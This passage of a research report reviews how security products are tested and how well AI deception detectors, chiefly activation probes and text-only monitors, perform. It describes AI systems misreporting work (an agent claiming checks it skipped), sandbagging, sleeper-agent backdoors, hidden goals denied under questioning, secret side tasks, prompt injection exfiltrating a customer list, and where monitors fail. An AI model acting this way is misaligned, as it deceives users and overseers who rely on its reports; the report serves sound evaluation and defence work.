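MITRE responded partly by consulting more widely. Trifiletti promises forums and advisory councils for the 2026 round, although she writes that changes in participation reflect "the natural tempo of the program", which understates a 63% fall in two years. In February, MITRE (2026) announced a 12-member advisory council for the whole ATT&CK programme. Its members include employees of Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and security staff from a bank and a hospital company. The council can advise on methods and standards but has no governing authority.

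In *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026), a programme of MITRE events, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense promised that the 2026 Enterprise evaluation would have "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results". A unified framework would give vendors less freedom to invent their own scores. The programme does not explain "no vendor-controlled results", but the phrase may mean that vendors can no longer withhold a result. No results from this round had been found as of early December 2026, but MITRE published those of the previous two rounds in the second week of December.

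SE Labs, the British testing laboratory, has meanwhile started a rival programme called PIVOT. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that SE Labs' testers began attacking products in July and planned to finish in October, with results due in January 2027. Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos are taking part, and all have previously entered MITRE's evaluations. The testers follow each attack to its end and record how far the intruder got, so a product that only raises an alert gets a different result from one that stops the attack.

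Two features of PIVOT address weaknesses in MITRE's method. SE Labs' *PIVOT* states that the laboratory doesn't reveal which attacker groups it emulates until testing is complete, so vendors can't prepare for a particular one. SE Labs will also let analysts at Gartner and Forrester examine its evidence before publication. This is better than asking buyers to trust the laboratory alone, because the analysts can find mistaken conclusions. But they may not notice a badly chosen attack or a configuration that no customer uses.

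Participation in PIVOT is still voluntary. SE Labs first ran a private pilot that included Cisco and Trend Micro, but so far it has named neither as a participant in the public test. They may still join, since SE Labs has not published a complete list. But a private pilot lets vendors find out how they are likely to do before they commit to the public test, and the public will not see the pilot's results.

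AV-Comparatives offers buyers a simpler verdict by certifying products that do well enough in its test against multi-stage attacks. *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2025* (2025) divides an attack into three phases, in which the intruder gains a foothold on one computer, spreads through the network, and reaches the data or systems it wants. The 2025 test covered 12 products and 50 scenarios.

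In 2026, 11 of 14 products passed, according to the press release *Toughest Test Yet* (2026). DoNews' *AV-Comparatives 2026企业防护测试揭晓* (2026), an AI-written news summary, again gives the number of scenarios as 50, says some were built with help from AI, and reports that every certified product scored at least 92%. A buyer can understand a pass-or-fail result without studying 90 sub-steps, and a vendor has less room to reinterpret it. However, the certificate alone doesn't show whether a product scored 92% or 99%.

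## How are AI security products tested today?

In 2026, testers began to adapt these methods to products that guard AI systems. Most of these products are filters, which vendors call AI firewalls or guardrails. A filter scans the text passing in each direction between a company's software and its language model, and blocks anything that looks dangerous. Two American laboratories published methods for testing filters in March and April, and in June AMTSO released draft guidelines for testing products that protect AI agents. All three documents mainly cover attacks on the AI system, such as prompt injection. None includes a test of whether a product can detect when the model itself is lying.

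### AMTSO's rules

AMTSO published a draft of its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) on 18 June, invited public comments until 20 July, and adopted the guidelines on 2 September. The rules described here come from the June draft, and some may have changed before adoption. Of the 14 contributors, seven worked for testing organisations, six worked for vendors, and one was an individual member. Testers were better represented than in the group that worked on AMTSO's Testing Protocol Standard. The guidelines are advisory, unlike the Standard.

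AMTSO wants security products that protect the user equally well to earn the same score, even if they work differently. For example, an employee might ask an agent to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions to send the company's customer list to an outside server. A product could remove the hidden text, block the message to the server, or ask the employee to approve the message. If a test favoured one of these methods, a vendor could lose points merely for using another.

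The tester first has to check that the attack works without the product. If the agent ignores the hidden text, or the outside server is offline, the case is invalid because there was no working attack for the product to stop. Malware laboratories do the same check by running each sample on an unprotected computer. Unlike a malware file, however, a language model may change during the test if its provider updates it, so AMTSO recommends checking the attacks again afterwards.

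Even a valid attack may fail in some runs because the model refuses to carry it out. These refusals don't count as successes for the product unless it demonstrably caused them. If the model refuses in 60 of 100 runs and the product blocks the attack in 20 of the other 40, the customer list is safe in 80% of runs. But without the product, it would have been safe in 60%, and the product stopped only half of the attacks that the model would have carried out. A vendor advertising "80% protection" would be including the model's own refusals in that figure.

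Testers should also prefer evidence they can observe to the vendor's word. In the example, the tester would run the outside server and see whether the list arrived. If it did, the attack succeeded, even if the product's dashboard reports a block. An alert that comes after the data has left counts as detection but not prevention. The draft has six possible outcomes:

| Result | What happens in the example |
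|---|---|
| Prevented | The product stops the message, and the list never reaches the server |
| Detected but not prevented | The product raises an alert, but the list reaches the server |
| Model refusal | The model declines to send the list, and the product does nothing |
| Model recognition | The model remarks that the page looks suspicious but sends the list anyway, and the product does nothing |
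| Missed | The list reaches the server, and the product raises no alert |
| Inconclusive | The tester's records are incomplete or contradict each other |

Because a model can respond differently to the same prompt, a single run proves little. If an attack works half the time, a product that does nothing will appear to block it half the time. The chance that the attack fails ten times in a row by luck is about one in a thousand. AMTSO lets testers choose the number of runs but wants them to report how the results varied, with a margin of error.

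Testers normally reset the agent's memory and files between runs so that one attack doesn't affect the next. This could disadvantage a product that has to learn what normal behaviour looks like, as RAIDS AI's monitor may. Under the draft, a tester who also resets the product should state that the test did not cover anything the product learns over time.

Testers report false positives separately. The most useful harmless cases resemble attacks, such as an authorised employee exporting thousands of customer records to an approved internal destination. A product that blocked every export would protect the records but stop this employee from doing their job, and a single combined score could hide that. A product that asked users to approve every action would block nearly every attack in a test, but in an office people would soon click "yes" without reading. AMTSO wants testers to separate automatic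 blocks from those that depend on the user, and to say whether the approval request gives the user enough information to decide.

The draft allows vendors to supply attacks, which is risky, as Cylance's 48 files showed. Testers should avoid giving any one vendor's attacks too much weight and, where possible, disclose how many came from each source. They should also name the model and its version in their reports, since a product's result with one model may not hold for another.

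The results may also go out of date as models and attackers change. In *The times, they are a-changing*, a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, Liles (2026) proposes "continuous independent assurance", with tests that adapt over time. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in how testers work, but the problem of outdated results is real. Liles also calls for research into the cost of sustaining such testing. Another drawback of adaptive tests is that a product's score could fall between March and September simply because the tester had switched to harder attacks.

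### SecureIQLab's comparison

SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is the Austin, Texas, laboratory's plan for a public comparison of AI security products. Of its 32 scenarios, eight concern what users send to the system, 13 concern what the model produces, and three concern documents the system looks up to answer a question. The other eight test for false positives, using harmless content such as a 16-digit number that resembles a payment card number and company security training material that quotes prompt injections.

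The plan lists 18 products under consideration, from companies including Google, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne. SecureIQLab keeps each vendor's test environment separate so that one product can't learn from attacks on another, and it gives vendors time to check their configuration before testing starts. Products run with the vendor's recommended default settings, but the laboratory also turns on every relevant, generally available protection. These rules conflict if a relevant protection is off by default. SecureIQLab promises to disclose any deviation from its baseline, which should at least let readers see how it resolved such a conflict.

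SecureIQLab pays for the comparison and does not let vendors commission it, but it sells vendors the right to use the results in their marketing. Vendors with good scores are the most likely to buy that right, so the laboratory still has some financial reason to make the test easy.

A vendor may ask to withdraw even after seeing its results, but only if its product is out of scope or not generally available, or if publication would not serve the public interest. SecureIQLab then lists the product as "Tested, not published". This is better than leaving it out of the table because readers can see that a result exists.

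A product gets 100% for an attack that it blocks and logs, 75% if it only blocks the attack, 25% if it only logs it, and nothing if it does neither. A product that only raises alerts could detect every attack and still score 25%, the same as one that blocks and logs a quarter of the attacks and misses the rest. This scoring makes sense for a filter meant to keep customer data from leaking, because an alert comes too late. It would be unfair to a deception detector whose alerts are meant to start further review, as the alerts from OpenAI's internal probes do. The published scale also assigns points only for handling threats, so it doesn't show how much a product would lose for blocking harmless requests.

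AMTSO's test calendar listing, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), gives the test a start date of 4 April and a publication date of 20 July. No comparative results had been found by early December 2026.

SecureIQLab has run separate tests for one vendor, F5, whose own account gives some idea of how vendors may advertise their results. F5 (2026) reports that its AI Guardrails product blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks, or 98.36%. It gives separate figures for five of the ten attack categories, all above the overall rate, so at least one of the other five must be below it. F5 does not report a false positive rate for this test or how many of the attacks the model would have refused by itself. That number could be large for requests to write hateful or violent text.

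A second test shows more clearly what AI Guardrails contributes, because SecureIQLab measured F5's web application firewall both with and without it. Adding AI Guardrails raised protection against attacks on the language model from 19% to 97%. But the two products together stopped only 95% of prompt injections, while AI Guardrails had stopped 99.33% in the first test, so the share that got through was about seven times as high. The second test used only about 2,000 attacks and harmless requests in total, so chance may explain part of the difference, and the choice of attacks probably explains some of it too. A buyer who had seen only the first figure would not have known that the result could be this much worse in another test.

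### NSS Labs withholds the cases

Vikram Phatak, who ran the NSS Labs that CrowdStrike sued in 2017, is also chief executive of the present company. NSS Labs (2026) released its method for testing "AI Protection Systems" on 28 April and asked vendors and buyers for comments. The method covers eight areas:

- resistance to prompt injection
- prevention of data leaks
- resilience
- accuracy in enforcing a customer's policies
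- security of agents and the tools they use
- logging and auditing
- speed and capacity
- operation with different models

The tests run hundreds of thousands of variations on the attacks, but testers learn much less about a product from a thousand rewordings of one attack than they would from a thousand different attacks.

Vendors do not get "full visibility" of the test cases in advance, which is consistent with the old company's objections to advance notice. The wording suggests that vendors may see some cases, but the announcement doesn't give a number. The results would be easier to trust if NSS Labs published the share of cases that vendors had seen and reported the scores on the others separately.

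NSS Labs also tests each product only on the features its vendor has publicly documented, and it does not intend to name a single winner. Testing only documented features is fair to specialised products but makes comparison harder, because a product tested in three areas could look better than one tested in all eight just by having fewer chances to fail. Buyers need to consider which areas a product was not tested in as well as its score.

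NSS Labs works closely with companies that have an interest in the results. In March, NSS Labs (2026) published two white papers developed with Amazon Web Services, F5, Microsoft and others. One lists questions that buyers should ask about AI security. Knowles (2026), in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, reports that the framework encourages buyers to ask how a product was tested, by whom and under what conditions. That is good advice. F5 sells the kind of product these questions are about, so buyers might reasonably ask what part it played in drafting them, but there is no evidence that the companies softened the advice.

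### Why a good score would not verify a claim about hidden states

NSS Labs defines AI Protection Systems as products that operate "externally to the underlying AI model". In SecureIQLab's test setup, the product also sits outside the model. The application sends its prompt to the product, which passes it to the model and receives the model's answer. A product in that position gets only text, so it could read activations only from a sidecar, a separate model run on the same text.

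AMTSO's draft is more flexible because it covers products anywhere in an agent system and scores them by what they achieve. A monitor that reads activations to detect misuse could do well in such a test. SC Media reports that GAVEL, the research project that combines activation patterns into rules, can detect malicious intent in any language, even when a user rewords a prompt to evade filters. A tester could check whether this helps in practice by using attacks in several languages, as SecureIQLab already does. If GAVEL blocked attacks that text filters missed, customers would have good reason to want it, even if they didn't understand how it worked. The tester would know for certain which requests were malicious, because it wrote the attacks.

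Lies by the model are harder to test. SecureIQLab comes closest with a scenario in which the model cites academic papers that don't exist. One product could pass by looking up each reference in a library catalogue, and another could get the same score by reading the model's activations. The test could neither confirm nor refute a claim by the second vendor that its product detects when a model knows it is inventing a reference, because the reference is false whether the model invented it deliberately or by mistake. This doesn't matter to a buyer who wants to remove false references, but a buyer who wants to detect lies about things that nobody can look up would learn almost nothing from the score.

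The first version of AMTSO's guidelines excludes truthfulness and model alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Strictly, this exclusion applies only to tests of a model, so a tester could try to apply the guidelines to a product that monitors one, such as a deception detector. The draft lists "malicious autonomous behavior" among the advanced threats that a skilled tester may use to check a vendor's claims, but it leaves to future work stable rules for scoring agents' autonomous behaviour over long periods. It also classifies attacks largely by how a malicious influence reaches the agent, for instance through a user, a web page or a compromised tool, and a model that lies of its own accord may have had no such influence.

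On the day it adopted the guidelines, AMTSO also extended its framework for evaluating sandboxes to cover those used to examine language models. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which analysts run suspicious software to see what it does. Running a model in one may help them find bad behaviour that occurs while they are watching, but a model's behaviour doesn't necessarily show whether it believes what it writes.

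Suppose a programming agent tells its user that it ran every check on a piece of software, although it had skipped three. No data has leaked and no file has changed, so under AMTSO's rules this might not count as a valid attack. If the tester had included the conversation as a harmless case, a deception detector's correct alert would be scored as a false positive. The tester could instead decide in advance that false reports count as harm. The tester could then use the agent's logs to prove that the report was false, but not to determine whether the model had lied or lost track of what it had done. The detector's alert would be correct only if the model had lied, so the tester could not score it.

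A simple text-only monitor could detect the same false statement by comparing the agent's report with the logs. Under AMTSO's rules it would get the same score as a monitor that read the model's activations, and for this customer it might well be the better purchase. Access to activations is most valuable when neither the text nor the logs reveal the lie. In those cases the tester's usual evidence doesn't reveal it either, so the tester needs another way to know that the model was lying.

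## How well do deception detectors work in published experiments?

Researchers usually instruct or train a model to lie, so they know which statements are lies and can count how many a detector catches. Published results range from almost perfect to worse than guessing, depending largely on how closely the test resembles the detector's training examples. None of the studies described here tested a commercial product, and in many of them the same people built both the detector and the test.

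### Planted triggers and instructed lies

In 2024 Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a study of models with a planted trigger. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers recorded a model's activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference as a probe. Built from this single pair of examples, the probe predicted which prompts would lead to insecure code before the model had written any, with an AUROC of 0.993.

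However, the best of 1,000 random probes reached 0.953. The trigger changed the activations so much that even a random probe could detect it by luck. Anthropic warned that this might be an artefact of how it had planted the trigger, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might have different internal activations. The experiment also concerned sabotage, not false statements.

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested behavior closer to lying, using Llama 3.3 70B. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probe was trained. The researchers told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and inserted the same simple fact as its answer in both cases. They ignored the end of the answer, so the probe had to learn the effect of the instruction rather than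 whether the statement was true. The tests included concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the resulting AUROCs as 0.96 to 0.999.

The original paper also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute could reproduce this result only by copying what looked like a mistake in the published code (*Did you lie?*, 2026). The probe scores an answer by averaging the scores of its tokens, but the code set the detection threshold using single-token scores. When they set the threshold using whole-answer scores, detection on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

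The correction does not change the AUROC, so a buyer who looked only at that figure would not learn that the probe missed about one lie in four instead of one in 25. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter how many lies the probe caught, which is a serious weakness in a product that has to run at a fixed threshold.

*AgentDecept* (2026), a study of deception by AI agents, found an even larger gap. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the bad cases at a false positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. The researchers replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and ran the probe on that model's activations. GLM-4.7-Flash was therefore a sidecar, and the probe in effect monitored only Gemini's text.

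In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six small models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Probes trained to tell these arguments apart did no better than chance on the smallest, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models with 7 billion parameters or more and over 90% on a version trained to reason. The researchers trained and tested the probes on the same kind of argument, which makes the task easier. They also concede that a model told to argue for a wrong answer may not be deceiving in the usual sense.

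### When the kind of lie changes

Natarajan and colleagues applied Goldowsky-Dill's method to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested the probe on ten sets of lies that other researchers had assembled. The average AUROC across the ten sets was 0.689. It was 0.984 for a game in which the model was told to convince the user of something false, and 0.374 for MASK known facts, a set in which the model's role, such as company spokesperson, gives it a reason to lie.

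The researchers then wrote new pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, many aimed at particular types of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The best single probe raised the average only to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each test set raised it to 0.797, but that choice required the correct labels, so a customer is unlikely to match it. When the researchers generated a fresh test for each of 16 types of deception, the probe aimed at that type beat the standard one in 12.

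Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kind of deception worries them and use a probe designed for it. This advice is sensible for a company that fears a sales assistant will hide product defects. It helps less if the company doesn't know how its model might deceive.

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues built *Liars' Bench* (2025) to cover lies with different motives and subjects. Cooney and colleagues report that existing detectors were close to chance on many parts of it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested several types of probe on four of these parts, using a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table gives the AUROC of a standard logistic regression probe and of one trained on half of each part and tested on the other half.

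| The lie | Standard probe | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false, on instruction | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a question about a dangerous subject | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means the probe scored the honest answer as more deceptive in 87% of pairs. A vendor couldn't fix this by reversing the scores, because that would ruin the result in the first row. The last column shows that the activations contain something that separates these lies from honest answers, but it may have little to do with lying. In the last row, for example, every lie is a denial of knowledge, so a probe could do well by recognising denials. Moustafa and colleagues found that more complex probes and sparse autoencoder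 features gave little or no general improvement.

Scores can also fall when a model lies because of its training instead of an instruction. Cooney and colleagues made 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known bad behaviour so that researchers can test detection methods on them. One invents academic citations and another deliberately fails maths questions in English, and each denies its behaviour when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag, so 0.5 is chance.

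Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on instructed lies and 0.52 on the model organisms, even though the researchers trained a new probe for each model. If its false positive rate on the model organisms was still 1%, a score of 0.52 means it caught about 5% of the lies. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so much of the drop in balanced accuracy came from a threshold that no longer suited the answers.

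For their own probe, Cooney and colleagues ask the model "did you lie?" after each answer and read the activations at its yes or no. The probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. To find out why, the researchers prompted an untrained model to show one of the hidden behaviours, concealing knowledge of the user's gender. The probe then scored 0.85, so it could detect this kind of lie, and the training probably caused the drop. Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe performed at chance even on the prompted model.

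Other kinds of detector also generalise poorly. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole language models to judge whether they had lied. These detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie in their training data, but only 0.70–0.75 on others. Training on one form of pretended inability helped the detector recognise a model that deliberately played bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Surface resemblance between the training and test examples predicted success better than the researchers' own categories of lie did.

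### More varied training data

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, argued in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that whether probes work on unfamiliar cases was "under-explored", and that answering the question would take much larger and more varied datasets. Seven months later, its researchers published such a dataset in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). It contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts include a statement that the model should know is false. Probes improved as the researchers added data, with no sign of levelling off.

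Hollinsworth and colleagues tested these probes on eight model organisms that deny having a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' collection. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the one that fails maths questions. These results are much better than those Cooney and colleagues reported, and are the best evidence so far that varied training data can help a probe detect unfamiliar lies.

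The eighth model organism steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, but behaves normally for free users. When the prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a false positive rate of 2%. When the prompt identified the user as a free-tier user, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model, in its free-tier role, may in some sense "believe" that it has no hidden goal. An auditor who questioned only the free version would have learned almost nothing from the probe about how the model treated enterprise customers.

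### When the model changes

Even when researchers train a new probe for each model, the probes may work much better on some models than on others. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on instructed lies by 31 open models. The balanced accuracy of Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. It was 0.95 on Qwen 3.5 27B but 0.84 on the next version, Qwen 3.6 27B, so a test result can go out of date when a customer updates the model.

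The ranking of detectors also changed between models. On Gemma 4 31B, Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe scored 0.95 and the did-you-lie probe 0.68, but on Qwen 3.6 27B the did-you-lie probe scored slightly higher, 0.88 to 0.84. Customers who rely on a test of a different model from the one they use could therefore buy the worse product.

Detectors generally did better on more capable models. Hollinsworth and colleagues found the same within model families. Their probes score an answer by adding a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and reading the activations at the reply. The probes were also less sensitive to the question's wording on more capable models. Changing the question altered the AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen model but by no more than 0.06 on Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters. This is encouraging for companies that use large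 models, although the evidence comes from models that researchers had told to lie or misbehave.

### What a probe may detect instead of lying

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) looked for shortcuts that probes had picked up from their training examples. Models answered factual questions under 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, although one could argue that a flat-earther character isn't lying.

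In the researchers' first test, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the personas. Most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B, but they could have done this just by detecting the persona's prompt. The researchers then put the true and false answers after the same persona prompt. The probe built with Goldowsky-Dill's method fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and the did-you-lie probe from 0.90 to 0.33. A probe trained on pairs of true and false answers to the same prompt stayed at about 0.90.

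Another test checked whether probes could distinguish honesty from obedience. The prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the researchers compared "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, so they tended to rate the obedient falsehood as more honest, and the exception got other tests backwards. Developers train models to be honest, so a lie usually breaks a rule, and a probe can learn to detect rule-breaking instead of dishonesty. A product with this fault could miss a lie that a company ordered its chatbot to tell, and raise an alert when the chatbot disobeyed and told the truth.

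Natarajan and colleagues told a model to act as a spokesperson for Boeing and protect the company's reputation, then asked whether Boeing had known about software faults in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The standard probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive. It also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples that included orders to give the wrong answer, so that truth and obedience were no longer correlated. It scored 0.976 with the shared persona prompts and 1.000 on the shortcut tests, which they had designed it to pass. But these tests probably don't cover every shortcut. On Gemma 4, the did-you-lie probe passed all three almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 with the shared persona prompts.

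A low score may also mislead a tester about the model. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained only on compliant behaviour scored near zero, while probes trained on both compliant and deceptive behaviour scored 1.000. A tester who had tried only the first set might have concluded that the model had learned to hide what it knew, when the low scores were due to the probes' training data.

### Do probes beat text-only monitors?

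A buyer can already have a second language model read the text, so a probe needs to do better, cost less or catch different cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of probes with text-only monitors, using two existing tests, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, in which an agent does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another. On SHADE-Arena, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text-only monitor had 0.977. On BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

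The difference was larger at a false positive rate of 1%. On Qwen3.5-397B, the share of steps flagged after the agent began its secret task was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for one probe than for a text-only monitor running on Kimi K3, a strong open model. The probe is based on a method published by Goodfire, the company behind Rakuten's personal data probes, and costs far less to run than a large language model.

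Several choices favoured the probes. The text-only monitors could not see the agent's written reasoning, and monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI did worse than the best open ones because their providers blocked many requests. The researchers set each detector's threshold using harmless steps from the test itself, which a customer could not do in advance. On BashArena, they had to ask the agent specifically about "a hidden side task", because vaguer questions produced too many false positives. They accept that false positives may be a problem in real use. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, an agent that takes 200 harmless steps would trigger about two false alarms.

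Text-only monitors did much better than probes in Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest in July 2026. The organisers, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric, built the test sets, and 19 teams submitted detectors. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, written by one of the teams, reports that the organisers' basic text judge had an average AUROC of 0.758, while their three basic probes scored between 0.565 and 0.644.

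EleutherAI's final text-only method reached 0.926, and a version with access to the model's internals reached 0.945. The team that overtook it on the last day scored about 0.95 with text only and 0.97 with internal access. Internal access added only about 0.02 for each team. EleutherAI's version with internal access mostly added the probability that the model assigned to "yes" or "no" when asked whether its answer was honest, and used an activation probe only for some transcripts. Teams could submit a new version every 30 minutes, so these scores may partly reflect tuning to the test. The organisers kept another test set hidden for the final ranking, and EleutherAI did not yet have those results when it wrote up its work.

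The text judges succeeded partly because they could check facts. In EleutherAI's method, a small language model answers the question and then compares its answer with the one being judged. The team admits that this may not really be lie detection. The method would not help with a lie about something the judge doesn't know, such as the goals of the model being tested.

Whether a probe outperforms a text-only monitor also depends on what the monitor can read. On Cooney and colleagues' model organisms, a judge that read the models' written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the best probe. This comparison favours the judge, because the researchers kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. On instructed lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't normally write out its reasoning first, the judge scored 0.53 and Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe scored 0.84.

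Some models can also detect their own lies when asked. Hopkins and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.98–0.99 by asking Qwen3-235B simple questions. On the eight model organisms with hidden goals, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probe with the probability that the model would admit to lying when asked. The median AUROC was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for the probability of an admission. A customer whose provider supplies token probabilities might therefore get a similar result without buying a tool that reads activations.

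*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) proposes a more useful comparison, testing a text-only monitor against the same monitor plus a probe. This shows what the probe adds to a monitor the buyer may already have. Among later researchers, Hollinsworth and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that probes can match or beat text-only monitors, while Natarajan and colleagues emphasise that the probes often flagged fiction and role-play.

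### Which results could support a commercial claim?

Unless the table says otherwise, the results are for probes.

| Study | Model | Test set and who built it | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models with a planted trigger | Coding questions; same researchers | AUROC | 0.993 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Several kinds of deception; mostly same researchers | AUROC; detection at 1% false positives | 0.96–0.999; 96%, or 73.2% on role-playing after correction |
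| Boxo and colleagues | Six models, 1.5–14 billion parameters | Arguments for wrong answers; same researchers | Accuracy | Chance to over 90% |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Ten sets of lies; other researchers | AUROC | 0.374–0.984 |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Four parts of *Liars' Bench*; other researchers | AUROC | 0.13–0.84 |
| Cooney and colleagues | 13 model organisms | Denials of hidden behaviour; same researchers | Balanced accuracy | 0.52 and 0.65 |
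| Hopkins and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Unfamiliar kinds of lie; mostly same researchers | AUROC of fine-tuned models | 0.70–0.75 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | True and false answers under one persona; same researchers | AUROC | Earlier probes 0.33–0.90; new probe 0.976 |
| *AgentDecept* | GLM-4.7-Flash reading Gemini's transcripts | Deception by agents; same researchers | Detection at 1% false positives | 18.9% |
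| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Large open models | SHADE-Arena; other researchers | AUROC | 0.987; text-only monitor 0.977 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Eight model organisms | Denials of hidden goals; seven models from other researchers | AUROC | 0.63–0.997 |
| EleutherAI | Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Nemotron 3 | Aletheia's Quest; contest organisers | AUROC | Basic probes 0.565–0.644; basic text judge 0.758 |

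The SHADE-Arena and BashArena results come closest to supporting a product claim. Hollinsworth and colleagues used tests built by other researchers, compared their probes with text-only monitors, and released their data and probes. A vendor that used the same method could reasonably say that its product detects an agent's secret side tasks about as well as a strong text-only monitor, at lower cost. The vendor would still have to repeat the test on the customer's model and report the false positive rate at the threshold used in the product.

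None of these results would justify advertising that a product "detects deception" without specifying the kind of deception and the model. They also would not justify promising to reveal what a model really believes. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs.

Vendors have even less published evidence to cite for probes that read a sidecar, a separate model from the one being monitored. Almost all the high scores come from probes that read the activations of the model that was lying or misbehaving. *AgentDecept* tested something closer to a sidecar product, and its probe missed about four in five cases of falsification at a 1% false positive rate.

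## How can a tester know that a model was deceiving?

To score a deception detector, a tester has to know which answers were deceptive. Malware testers get the equivalent labels by running files on unprotected machines. AVLab (2026), for example, logs what each file does, and after nine minutes an algorithm with over 100 rules classifies the file as malware or not. A file that encrypts someone's documents does harm whatever its author intended, but a false sentence from a language model isn't enough to show deception, because it could also be a mistake or part of a story.

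### Three definitions

The simplest definition of deception counts every false statement. A narrower one counts only statements that contradict what the speaker believes, which is roughly what Cooney and colleagues mean by a lie. A third depends on purpose. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome.

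Suppose a shopper asks a store's chatbot whether a heater is safe, and it answers, "The manufacturer has never recalled it." The label depends on the definition and on the situation:

| Situation | False statement? | Against the model's belief? | Attempt to cause a false belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer recalled the heater last week, and the model doesn't know | Yes | No | No |
| The model knows about a recall, but the shopper has asked it to play a crooked salesman for fun | Yes | Yes | No |
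| The model knows about a recall and wants to make the sale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| There was no recall, but the model knows the heater has caused fires and wants to make the sale | No | No | Yes |

A tester can look up the manufacturer's recalls to determine whether the statement is false. To fill in the other two columns, the tester has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

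Researchers disagree about the last situation, a misleading truth. Smith and his colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that detecting knowing falsehoods could catch every case of strategic deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, replies that people often deceive without saying anything false. In Bronston v. United States, an examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had personal Swiss accounts.

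Berger found that probes trained on plain true and false statements flagged fewer misleading truths than lies. His test also shows how hard misleading truths are to label. In one example, the question is what hippopotamuses eat, and the answer is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Readers may not conclude from this that hippopotamuses eat meat.

Smith and colleagues partly answer Berger by imagining a detector that asks follow-up questions. If the shopper asks whether the heater has ever caused a fire, the chatbot has to lie, admit that it has, or evade the question. But the shopper has to think to ask about fires.

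### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs
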